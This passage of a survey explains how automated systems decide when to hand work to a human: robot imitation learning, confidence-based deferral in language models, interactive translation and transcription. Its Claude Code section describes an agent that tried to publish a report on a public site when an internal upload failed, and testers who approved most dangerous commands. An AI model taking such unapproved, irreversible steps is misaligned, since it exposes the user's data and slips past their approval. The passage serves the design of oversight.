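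The doubt test treats unfamiliar states as dangerous and familiar ones as safe, assuming that demonstrators avoid danger. This fails when the task requires precision. A robot may have seen many demonstrations of placing a ring over a peg, and its networks may predict nearly the same action, yet it can still miss.

### Fewer handovers, longer turns

A test at every timestep can pass control back and forth many times a minute. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, put a price on this:

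burden = L × handovers + human actions

L is the time one handover takes, measured in actions, and each intervention involves two handovers. If a supervisor takes over ten times for two actions each, the burden is 20L + 20. If she takes over twice for ten actions each, it is 4L + 20.

The same formula applies to the sales representative's email. If ten scattered tokens in the 45-token middle paragraph are in doubt, supplying them separately takes her 20L + 10, and writing the whole paragraph takes 2L + 45. Writing the paragraph is faster if a handover takes longer than typing two tokens, as almost any interruption does. If only the price is in doubt, supplying that single token takes 2L + 1, which is faster than writing the paragraph however long a handover takes.

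LazyDAgger, the 2021 method that Cohen and colleagues mention, lengthens interventions by using two error thresholds. It hands control to the human when its predicted error rises above the higher threshold, and takes control back only when the error falls below the lower one. While the human is in control, the system measures the error by comparing her action with the one it would have taken, instead of predicting it. During training it also adds random noise to her actions, so that she demonstrates recoveries from a wider range of states.

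On three simulated bodies, LazyDAgger made 46 to 79 per cent fewer handovers than SafeDAgger. It needed a similar number of demonstrator actions on two bodies but many more on the third, the four-legged ant. By the burden formula, LazyDAgger had the lower burden on one body whatever the handover time L, but on the other two only if a handover took longer than 4.3 actions for one and 7.6 for the other.

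Hoque and colleagues then had a real robot smooth, align and fold a cloth, with a human supervisor, in ten trials of each method.

| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Handovers | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions | 34 | 43 |
| Robot actions | 108 | 47 |
| Successful trials | 2 | 8 |

With LazyDAgger, the human made fewer than half as many handovers as with SafeDAgger but supplied nine more actions. Her share of all actions doubled from 24 to 48 per cent, partly because successful trials were shorter. LazyDAgger still took less of her time if a handover took more than 9/32 as long as an action. SafeDAgger often took control back before the human had got the robot past the difficult part.

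*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the supervisor set a budget, the share of timesteps at which she is willing to receive a request. The robot asks for help when a state is novel, measured by disagreement among its networks, or risky, meaning that another network estimates a low chance of completing the task from there. The risk test is meant to catch states that are familiar but difficult, such as the moment before a ring goes over a peg. With a budget of 1 per cent, the system sets each test's threshold at the level that 1 per cent of earlier states exceeded. Either test can trigger a request, so the total can exceed the budget. In a simulated ring-and-peg task, novelty triggered requests at 1.15 per cent of timesteps and risk at 0.79 per cent, nearly 2 per cent in total.

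They also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once for 350 timesteps. Between requests, the participants played a card memory game, which stood in for their other work. The comparison included HG-DAgger, a method from Kelly and colleagues in which the human watches constantly and decides when to take over.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
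|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No card game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Interventions lasted about 22 actions on average under LazyDAgger and 23 under ThriftyDAgger, so ThriftyDAgger's advantage probably came from better-timed requests for help. Participants found both methods less frustrating than the other two. Even with ThriftyDAgger, they spent half of the 350 timesteps operating a robot.

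### Blocks of actions

A robot that uses action chunking would ask one or two questions every second if it had a human approve each block of actions. In recent work, software tests each block instead, and hands control to a human for a longer stretch if the tests fail.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compares the first part of each proposed block with a memory of the demonstrations and corrections used for training. A block passes if the robot's cameras show a scene like one in memory and the proposed movements resemble those that followed it. The human takes over after several blocks in a row fail. While she operates the robot, the policy keeps proposing blocks in the background, and it regains control after several in a row pass.

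The two directions use different thresholds and different comparisons. While the robot acts, the system searches only the part of each stored run that matches the current phase of the task, because the same scene can call for different movements at different phases. After a human correction, it searches the whole memory, because the human may have completed part of the task. Across nine real tasks with a two-armed robot, the system led to more successes after retraining and took less of the operator's time than letting the operator decide when to step in.

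Waiting for several failed tests before asking for help avoids needless handovers, but the robot keeps acting in the meantime. That is reasonable while it folds a towel, but if the next block of actions would pour out a liquid, one failed test should be enough to stop it.

A test of the whole block can also miss errors near its end. *When to Switch* (2026) found that simulated robots did better when they planned 40 actions and carried out the first 20 than when they planned only 20, probably because errors grow towards the end of a block and the robots discarded their least accurate actions. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) generates several candidate blocks and carries out fewer actions when the candidates are more uncertain. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) derives a score for each action from a single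 block, which is faster. Both methods make the robot look again sooner without involving a human, but a score for each action could also show where in the block to ask for help.

### Steps of a plan

A robot that follows spoken instructions usually has a language model to choose steps, such as "put the bowl in the microwave", and a separate controller to carry them out. KnowNo, the system of Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, asks for help at the level of these steps:

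1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each letter a probability.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a human chooses.

If there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal, both may pass the threshold, and the robot then asks which one to heat.

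KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction, as Mohri and Hashimoto do for claims. KnowNo uses 400 example scenarios with known right answers. For a single-step task with a target of 75 per cent, the right option reaches the threshold in at least 75 per cent of new scenarios.

A pass rate of 75 per cent at each step is too low for a plan with several steps. If a plan has three independent steps, the right option would pass at all of them only 42 per cent of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on complete plans and scores each plan by the lowest probability given to any of its right steps. A plan whose right steps had probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 scores 0.3. If the threshold is set so that 75 per cent of these scores pass, the right option passes at every step in 75 per cent of plans. With three independent steps, that requires a pass rate of about 91 per cent at each.

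Ren and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that sorted three toy foods by a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the language model was given. With a target success rate of 75 per cent, the robot succeeded in 74 per cent of 50 trials, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked for help. It asked at 58 per cent of steps and at least once in 92 per cent of trials, so a robot that handed over the whole task whenever any step was in doubt would have handed over almost every task.

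A simpler method adds options until their probabilities reach a chosen total. It needed help at 72 per cent of steps, and at least once in every trial, to plan equally well. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reports that training the language model further can substantially reduce the share of steps that need help.

KnowNo's guarantee holds only if the human answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step. The human usually picks from the robot's list, so her answer is closer to approving a draft than to showing what she would have done unprompted.

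*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) shows that calibrating on individual steps can produce a system that never asks for help. Its agents follow written directions through photographed buildings. Suppose each route has ten steps and the agent is right and almost certain at eight of them. If the designer pools the steps from all routes and aims to cover 70 per cent of them, the easy steps alone meet the target. The system then keeps only the agent's top-ranked option at every step, so it never asks, even at the two hard ones. At a 70 per cent target, pooled calibration had this effect on two of the four agents tested.

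Their remedy, like KnowNo's, uses the worst step of each episode, but it works for routes of any length. It also keeps more options when the agent is less confident. They repeatedly split the same set of routes at random into calibration and test routes. On average, the share of test routes whose options included the right action at every step was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. The share was lower in buildings that the calibration routes had not covered.

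The guarantee is about the options that remain, and the agent may still choose wrongly among them. Feliren and colleagues let the operator set how many options can remain without the agent having to ask. If the operator allows two so that the agent asks less often, the agent takes the one it ranks higher, which may be the wrong one.

### How people answer software agents

In the user study of *Magentic-UI* (2025), a web agent agreed on a plan with participants before starting and asked for approval before some actions. They valued the joint planning, but six participants saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Two others wanted more checks than were strictly necessary. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan when they had just requested the change themselves. Several wanted to do other work while the agent ran.

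Researchers have also begun to test whether agents notice that they need to ask. *LHAW* (2026) takes long tasks with complete instructions and removes a goal, a constraint, an input or some context. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), models differed widely in how they sought clarification on these tasks. The paper adds that the usual benchmarks for long tasks don't vary when the clarification comes, so they can't show how much harm a late question does.

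Data from real use come mainly from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They had apparently moved from checking each action to watching the run and stepping in when something went wrong.

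The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of all its stops, 35 per cent were to offer a choice between approaches and 11 per cent were to get approval for an action. These categories come from Claude's own classification of the sessions, and they don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

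Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users granted 97 per cent of requests to approve a single action but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed. Users may read plans more carefully, but plans also give them more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't reflect attention alone.

In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so real users may refuse more often. Still, on these figures an approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe. If people approve 97 per cent of safe commands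 and 86 per cent of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by only about 1.1.

Anthropic responded by having an automated classifier check each action, and made this the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. The system still checks every action but asks the human far less often. However, the classifier is meant to detect harm, so it wouldn't flag an imitator for quoting a harmless price that the representative would never have quoted.

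### Time, irreversible actions and attention

Handing over a whole task gives the human much more work now that agents take on longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that public models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled human up to 27 hours, though the agent may finish much sooner. If the agent defers a 27-hour task at the start, the human takes on more than three eight-hour days of work.

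Suppose instead that the agent asks about single decisions, and that for each question the human needs an hour to catch up on the work so far and five minutes to answer. She could handle 24 of these questions in less time than the whole task would take her. Nearly all of that time goes to catching up, so it would help her to get several questions about the same part of the work together.

How long a system can wait for a reply depends on whether it can pause. LazyDAgger assumes that it can, which is true of a robot folding cloth but not of a car in traffic. A software agent can pause safely, but each pause slows the task. If the user takes ten minutes to reply to each request, twelve requests leave the agent idle for two hours. Approving a plan at the start causes only one delay, when the user is probably still at her desk.

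But approving a plan doesn't cover actions nobody foresaw. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A user's approval of the original upload would not have extended to publishing the report. A classifier blocked the attempt because it checked each action just before it took effect. For irreversible actions, a check at that point is necessary even if the human has already approved the plan.

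Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would ask four times if it asked only before irreversible ones. However, the sample consists of single actions, so it would miss harm that builds up over several steps that each look reversible.

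People can read four requests more carefully than 500, but Anthropic's testers missed five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. So asking less often is not enough to make approval reliable, which is another reason for an imitator to leave a doubtful price or recipient blank.

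## Can an imitator choose the size of its request as it goes?

An imitator can vary its unit of deferral within a text. It could ask the sales representative for one token when only the price is in doubt, and for a whole paragraph when a client makes a complaint unlike any it has seen. To choose between them, it needs to estimate how much work each request would give her and how likely it is to make a mistake on its own.

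### A cost for asking and a cost for writing

A simple model of the human's effort has two parts:

effort = F × queries + tokens written

F is the fixed time each query takes her, measured in multiples of the time she takes to write one token. It includes noticing the request, reading enough of the draft to answer, and getting back to other work. LazyDAgger's burden formula for robots has the same form. The calculations below apply the model to earlier examples and do not come from the papers.

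In the 100-token text where two models give "1" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the token rule averages 10 queries and 10 human-written tokens, while the whole-text rule averages 0.685 queries and 68.5 tokens. Suppose each query takes the representative as much effort as writing F tokens, on top of the writing itself. Her total effort is then 10F + 10 under the token rule and 0.685F + 68.5 under the whole-text rule, and the two are equal when F is about 6.3. Above that, deferring whole texts is less work for her, although she writes nearly seven times as much. At one token a second, the threshold is about six seconds, and finding her place in a half-written email could easily take longer.

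The break-even value of F is about 2 for a 10-token text and about 9 for texts of 400 tokens or more. In a long text, the human writes almost everything under the whole-text rule, so each query under the token rule spares her about nine tokens. But if only the price is in doubt, deferring that single token is less work for her whatever F is.

The model also shows when to merge two requests. Suppose g tokens that the imitator is sure of separate two doubtful ones. The total burden is 2F + 2 for separate requests and F + g + 2 for one request covering the whole stretch, so merging is better when g is less than F. With F at 6, the imitator should ask about a doubtful price and a doubtful discount together if three tokens separate them, but ask separately about a date thirty tokens later.

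The difficulty is that the imitator reaches the price before it knows whether it will doubt the discount. It can draft ahead to find out, but the draft may change once she supplies the price. If doubts arise at random, at one token in ten, there is nothing to predict. The imitator then writes nine tokens on average between doubts. If she writes m tokens each time it asks, her effort per token of text is

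(F + m) / (9 + m),

which rises with m if F is below 9 and falls if F is above 9. The best request is therefore either a single token or the rest of the text, and never anything in between. Requests of intermediate size help only if doubts come in clusters and the imitator can tell when it has reached one.

### Learning where to hand over

Rayan and Tewari train a separate model, called a rejector, to decide which parts of a sequence go to an expert. They leave the predictor, the model that writes the rest, unchanged. They design two rejectors because some experts can add one token to any prefix, while others can only finish a sequence that the predictor has started.

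The token-level rejector looks at the input and the prefix, which may already mix the predictor's tokens with the expert's. Its loss over a sequence of L tokens is

(1/L) × Σ (ℓⱼ if the predictor writes token j, or cⱼ if the expert does).

Here ℓⱼ is the predictor's error at token j and cⱼ is the penalty for asking, which may be constant or reflect the expert's errors. For a single token, the best decision is to defer if the expected error is larger than the expected penalty.

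The one-time rejector chooses a single point j, from which the expert writes everything. Its loss is

ℓ(tokens before j) + c̃ⱼ,

where c̃ⱼ is the cost of having the expert finish from there. If j is 1, the expert writes the whole sequence, and if j is L + 1, the expert writes nothing. This rejector sees only the input, so it picks the handover point before the predictor has written anything. An imitator that used it could not respond to a doubt that arose partway through a draft.

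The one-time loss can include the fixed penalty F, because there is at most one handover. The token-level loss adds a separate penalty for each deferred token, so five deferred tokens in a row add as much to the loss as five scattered ones, though a person would find the five in a row much easier.

Both losses are hard to minimize directly, because a small change in the rejector's score has no effect until it reverses a decision. Rayan and Tewari therefore train on smooth substitutes. In the token-level version, each term becomes

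ℓⱼ × φ(rⱼ) + cⱼ × φ(−rⱼ), with, for example, φ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)),

where rⱼ is the rejector's score and a positive score means "defer". They prove that the substitutes are consistent: for a given predictor, if the substitute loss approaches its lowest possible value, the original loss does too. The proof requires bounded losses and costs. For the token-level rejector, the cost of asking must also stay above zero, and for the one-time rejector, at least two handover points must differ in total cost. Consistency means that training aims at the right target given unlimited data and an unrestricted rejector. Separate bounds cover limited data, and neither result helps if the designer has misjudged what a query costs.

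The one-time rejector can do worse if it may hand over at any token. Each possible position acts like a separate expert, and neighbouring positions give almost the same result, so it is hard to learn from the training data which is better. Rayan and Tewari's bound on the error from limited data grows roughly with the square of the number of positions. They therefore allow handover only at a chosen set of positions. In their experiments, allowing it at every position was not the best choice, and doing so reduced performance more on news summaries than on travelling-salesman tours.

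In the tour task, a neural network plans a route through 50 cities, and an exact solver can complete it. Token-level deferral makes no sense there because the solver always produces a complete tour. In the summary task, a small language model writes up to 20 tokens, and a larger one is the expert. The researchers plotted loss against the number of deferred tokens and measured how much each method reduced the area under this curve relative to random deferral.

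| Method | Improvement on tours | Improvement on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Best whole-sequence deferral | 6.2% (± 2.1) | 0.4% (± 3.5) |
| One-time deferral | 11.5% (± 2.4) | 2.4% (± 4.0) |
| Token-level deferral | Not applicable | 7.6% (± 0.9) |
| Perfect rejector | 100% | 15.5% |

Token-level deferral achieved about half of the possible improvement on summaries. One-time deferral was clearly better than random on tours, but on summaries its advantage was smaller than the variation between runs. The measure counts deferred tokens but not queries, which amounts to setting F to zero, the most favourable assumption for token-level deferral.

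### Small models that call larger ones

Researchers have tested partial deferral most often with a large language model as the expert, because large models are accurate but expensive. *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (Shen, Lang and colleagues, 2024) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to choose, at every token, whether to write the token itself or call a larger model. The training data has no labels for which tokens to pass on. Instead, the probability of each correct token in training is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities, and the small model learns to give more weight to whichever model predicts that token better.

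On school mathematics problems, the small model solved 34.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 45 per cent with occasional calls to a model of 70 billion parameters. Switching between the two at random solved only 17 per cent. Accuracy was highest when the large model wrote some but not all of the tokens, and the best share varied by task. An imitator, by contrast, is most accurate when the representative writes everything, because the result is then exactly what she would have written. The only reason to defer less is to save her effort.

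In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked which disagreements between a small and a large model matter. Their small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, chose a different next token from the 32-billion-parameter model at 11 per cent of positions. At each of these positions, the large model completed the sentence from each of the two tokens, and a third model judged whether the meaning had changed. It judged that the meaning had changed at 4.9 per cent of all positions. The other differences were neutral, such as "let us" for "let's".

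They then trained a small network to spot the tokens that change the meaning, using only the small model's output. Across mathematics, science and programming questions, the large model wrote 11 to 15 per cent of the tokens. The combined system answered 46 per cent of questions correctly, against 10 per cent for the small model alone and 50 per cent for the large one. When they trained the network to send neutral differences to the large model as well, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 55 to 40 per cent at a similar share of tokens, because those differences used up calls that should have gone to the important tokens. An imitator could make the same distinction if its designer cares about a wrong price but not about "Hi" in place of "Hello".

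*RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests variable requests most directly. Its small model writes a command requesting a specific number of tokens, the large model supplies them, and the small model continues. Training gives the small model a bonus for solving a problem alone and a penalty for not asking when only the attempts with help succeed. With a small model of 1.7 billion parameters and a large one of 8 billion, the large model wrote 1.07 per cent of the tokens. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 42.5 to 49.5 per cent, about 60 per cent of the way to the large model's 54.1 per cent. When the researchers blocked the trained model from asking, it averaged about 44 per cent, so most of the gain came from the help. *CITER* (2025), an earlier method that scores every token with a separate network, reached 46.8 per cent in the same comparison, with the large model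 writing 1.34 per cent of the tokens.

Huang and colleagues also retrained the small model to request a fixed number of tokens every time.

| Tokens per request | Average accuracy | Share written by the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 49.4% | 1.32% |
| Always 100 | 49.6% | 2.87% |
| Always 500 | 51.2% | 5.37% |
| Chosen each time | 49.5% | 1.07% |

Choosing the length saved many tokens compared with always requesting 100, but few compared with always requesting 20. The share of tokens also doesn't show how many requests were made. If the large model always wrote the full amount, 1,000 tokens of text would involve about 0.66 requests of 20 tokens or 0.29 requests of 100. For a human expert, the longer requests would be less work if F were above about 42. F could plausibly be that high for someone who has to stop what she is doing and read a page of reasoning.

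*PyroDash* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) allows only one handover per problem, after which the large model finishes the answer. Unlike Rayan and Tewari's one-time rejector, the small model chooses when to hand over as it writes. At one setting, the large model wrote 1.9 per cent of the tokens, and accuracy was 54.6 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent for the large model alone. But the small model handed over only 1.2 per cent of problems, so nearly all of that accuracy must come from the small model, which had also received extra training.

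The timing of a request matters as well as its size. *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (2026), which has a large model write short corrective segments, points out that an early call can change more of the answer but is based on less evidence. The sales imitator faces the same trade-off. After the first sentence of a reply, there may be little sign that the imitator has misjudged the client's mood. By the third paragraph the mistake is clear, but the representative has more to rewrite.

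### Why a person can't take the large model's place

The shares of tokens deferred in these experiments are a poor measure of how much work a human expert would have. On the competition mathematics test, Fu and colleagues' system wrote about 18,400 tokens per problem and deferred 12.4 per cent of them, or roughly 2,300. A person answering these one at a time, at ten seconds each, would need more than six hours per problem.

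A large model can handle repeated calls because it can process all the text written since its last call in parallel and store the result. Lyu and colleagues note, however, that a commercial service may need the whole growing text again at every call and charge for reading it, an expense that the large model's share of tokens does not reflect. *TokenRouter* (2026) adds that a token often arrives while the model that should handle it is still busy with other work.

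Both problems are worse for people. If ten queries are spread evenly through a 100-token email and the representative starts from the top each time, she reads about 500 tokens to write ten. If the queries come close enough together for her to remember the earlier text, she reads at most 100. She may also be in a meeting when the next query arrives.

Training is another obstacle. Fu and colleagues used 7.6 million labelled tokens, and Huang and colleagues called the large model throughout training, a role no human could fill. A designer could train the imitator with a language model standing in for the representative, but what the imitator learns about asking may not transfer to her. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the small model did best with the large model it had trained with, and switching to an even larger one slightly lowered accuracy.

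Mathematics problems also have answers that a program can check, so the small model can learn from millions of tokens which requests were worthwhile. An imitator can only find out whether a request was necessary by asking the representative what she would have written, which requires another query.

### Translators who correct some words or some sentences

Translation researchers have studied smaller requests for longer. In interactive machine translation, the system proposes a sentence, the translator corrects the first wrong word, and the system writes a new ending that fits the correction. The translator supplies only single words but has to check the whole translation to find where they are needed. Two papers from 2010 used confidence scores to reduce this checking, one scoring sentences and the other scoring words. Both simulated the translator with existing Spanish-to-English translations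 of European Union bulletins.

*Balancing User Effort and Translation Error in Interactive Machine Translation* (González-Rubio, Ortiz-Martínez and Casacuberta, 2010) describes a system that kept its own translation of a sentence, without human review, if its confidence was high enough. Otherwise, a translator worked on the sentence interactively with the system. At one threshold, the translator entered 20 per cent fewer words, and the result scored 87 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation. Some of the differences from the reference were harmless, such as "e-commerce" for "electronic commerce".

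*On the Use of Confidence Measures within an Interactive-predictive Machine Translation System* (González-Rubio, Ortiz-Martínez and Casacuberta, 2010) simulates a translator who looks only at words the system has flagged. The translator corrected 30 per cent of the words, effort fell by 40 per cent, and the final text needed about four edits per 100 words to match the reference.

The word-level saving is twice as large, and the text scored almost 60 BLEU points higher than a fully automatic translation, but the simulation generously assumes that the translator trusts every flag and can correct a word without regard to its context, even if the words before it are wrong. The flags were also poor. At the best threshold they were wrong for 37 per cent of words, while giving every word the same label could be wrong for as few as 41 per cent. A real translator would soon start checking the unflagged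 words as well, which would remove much of the saving.

Both papers measure effort by the number of words the translator enters, with a constant effort per word that is meant to include reading the system's new suggestion. In the two-part model, this is equivalent to counting every one-word request as F + 1. The constant is the same whether the translator has two new words to read or twenty.

### Choosing the kind of answer

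A system can also vary what it asks the human to do. In *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Kreutzer and Riezler (2019) trained a network to choose one of four options for each sentence a translation system produced: ask a human for a full correction, ask a human to mark the correct parts, train on the system's own output, or skip the sentence. They measured human effort as one unit per character edited in a correction or per word clicked in marking, and counted the last two options as zero. The network's reward was the improvement in translation quality divided by one plus the effort.

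The researchers simulated the feedback from reference translations of TED talks. Scores are on the BLEU scale, where the system started at 24.84.

| Feedback | Score after training | Human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full correction only | 25.60 | 417,000 |
| Marking only | 25.10 | 32,000 |
| Own output only | 25.33 | 0 |
| Chosen among these three | 25.23 | 18,000 |
| Chosen among these three and skipping | 25.23 | 68,000 |

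The network with three options achieved about half of the gain from full correction with less than a twentieth of the human effort. But training on the system's own output did at least as well with no human effort, so choosing among the options brought no clear benefit on this test. On a second test, with literary books, a network that chose only between correction and marking scored slightly higher than full correction, with about a seventh of the human effort.

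The network also didn't learn which sentences needed which kind of feedback. It behaved much like a rule that ignores the sentence and picks the option with the best record three-quarters of the time, and another at random otherwise. Kreutzer and Riezler updated the network after batches of 32 sentences, which made it hard to tell which choice had led to an improvement. An imitator that learned this way might discover how often to ask for help, but not at which points in a sequence to ask.

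The measure of human effort leaves out reading, although a person must read a whole sentence to mark its correct parts. Adding a fixed amount of effort per sentence would reduce the advantage of marking. The option that requires no human effort is also risky for an imitator, because its own choices are not evidence about the demonstrator.

### Segments chosen by a clock

The best evidence from real people comes from correcting speech transcripts. Sperber, Simantzik and colleagues found in *Segmentation for Efficient Supervised Language Annotation with an Explicit Cost-Utility Tradeoff* (2014) that people took longer per word on short segments than on long ones, as would be expected if each segment adds a fixed amount of time. They therefore let an algorithm choose where each segment begins and ends.

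In the paper's opening example, a speech recogniser transcribes "a bright cold day in April, and the clocks" with "they" for "day", "apron" for "April" and "a" for "the". One correct word separates each error from the next. Under the two-part model, with effort now measured in words, correcting the three errors separately takes 3F + 3, and retyping the five-word stretch takes F + 5. Retyping the stretch takes less effort if F is more than one word.

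The method works in three steps:

1. Each participant transcribes 200 practice segments of varied length and difficulty. From these, a statistical model learns to predict that person's time from a segment's length, the duration of the audio and the recogniser's confidence.
2. A second model predicts how many errors the person would remove from each possible segment of up to 20 words.
3. An optimizer chooses the set of segments that takes the least predicted time while bringing the predicted error rate below a target.

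Participants saw the recogniser's text before and after each segment but typed the segment from scratch, so this is deferral in the strict sense. For comparison, they also worked through segments that followed natural phrase boundaries and averaged 8.6 words, starting with the least certain segments.

Three people transcribed two talks with each method, in alternating order. Chosen segments cut the average time by 24 per cent, from 44 minutes 22 seconds to 33 minutes 37 seconds, with the same final error rate of about 12.5 per cent. All three people were faster with the chosen segments but said they felt harder, because the phrase boundaries made more sense to them. In *Transcribing Against Time* (2017), Sperber, Neubig and colleagues instead fixed the time available and chose segments to correct as many errors as possible.

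A second experiment had less clear results. Four people marked word boundaries in Japanese text to train a program, with a time budget of 30 minutes. The segments the algorithm chose produced a more accurate program for all four people, but took each of them longer than the comparison method, and three went over the budget. The time model had learned from a balanced mix of examples, whereas the algorithm picked mostly difficult ones. An imitator that asks only when it is unsure would have the same problem if it estimated the representative's time from her routine emails.

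The transcription method also has an advantage over an imitator, because every doubtful word is known before the optimizer chooses any segment. The recogniser produces its whole transcript first, and correcting one word doesn't change what the speaker said next. When an imitator asks about a price, the answer can create new doubts later in the email or remove existing ones, so the imitator would have to choose its segments again after each reply.
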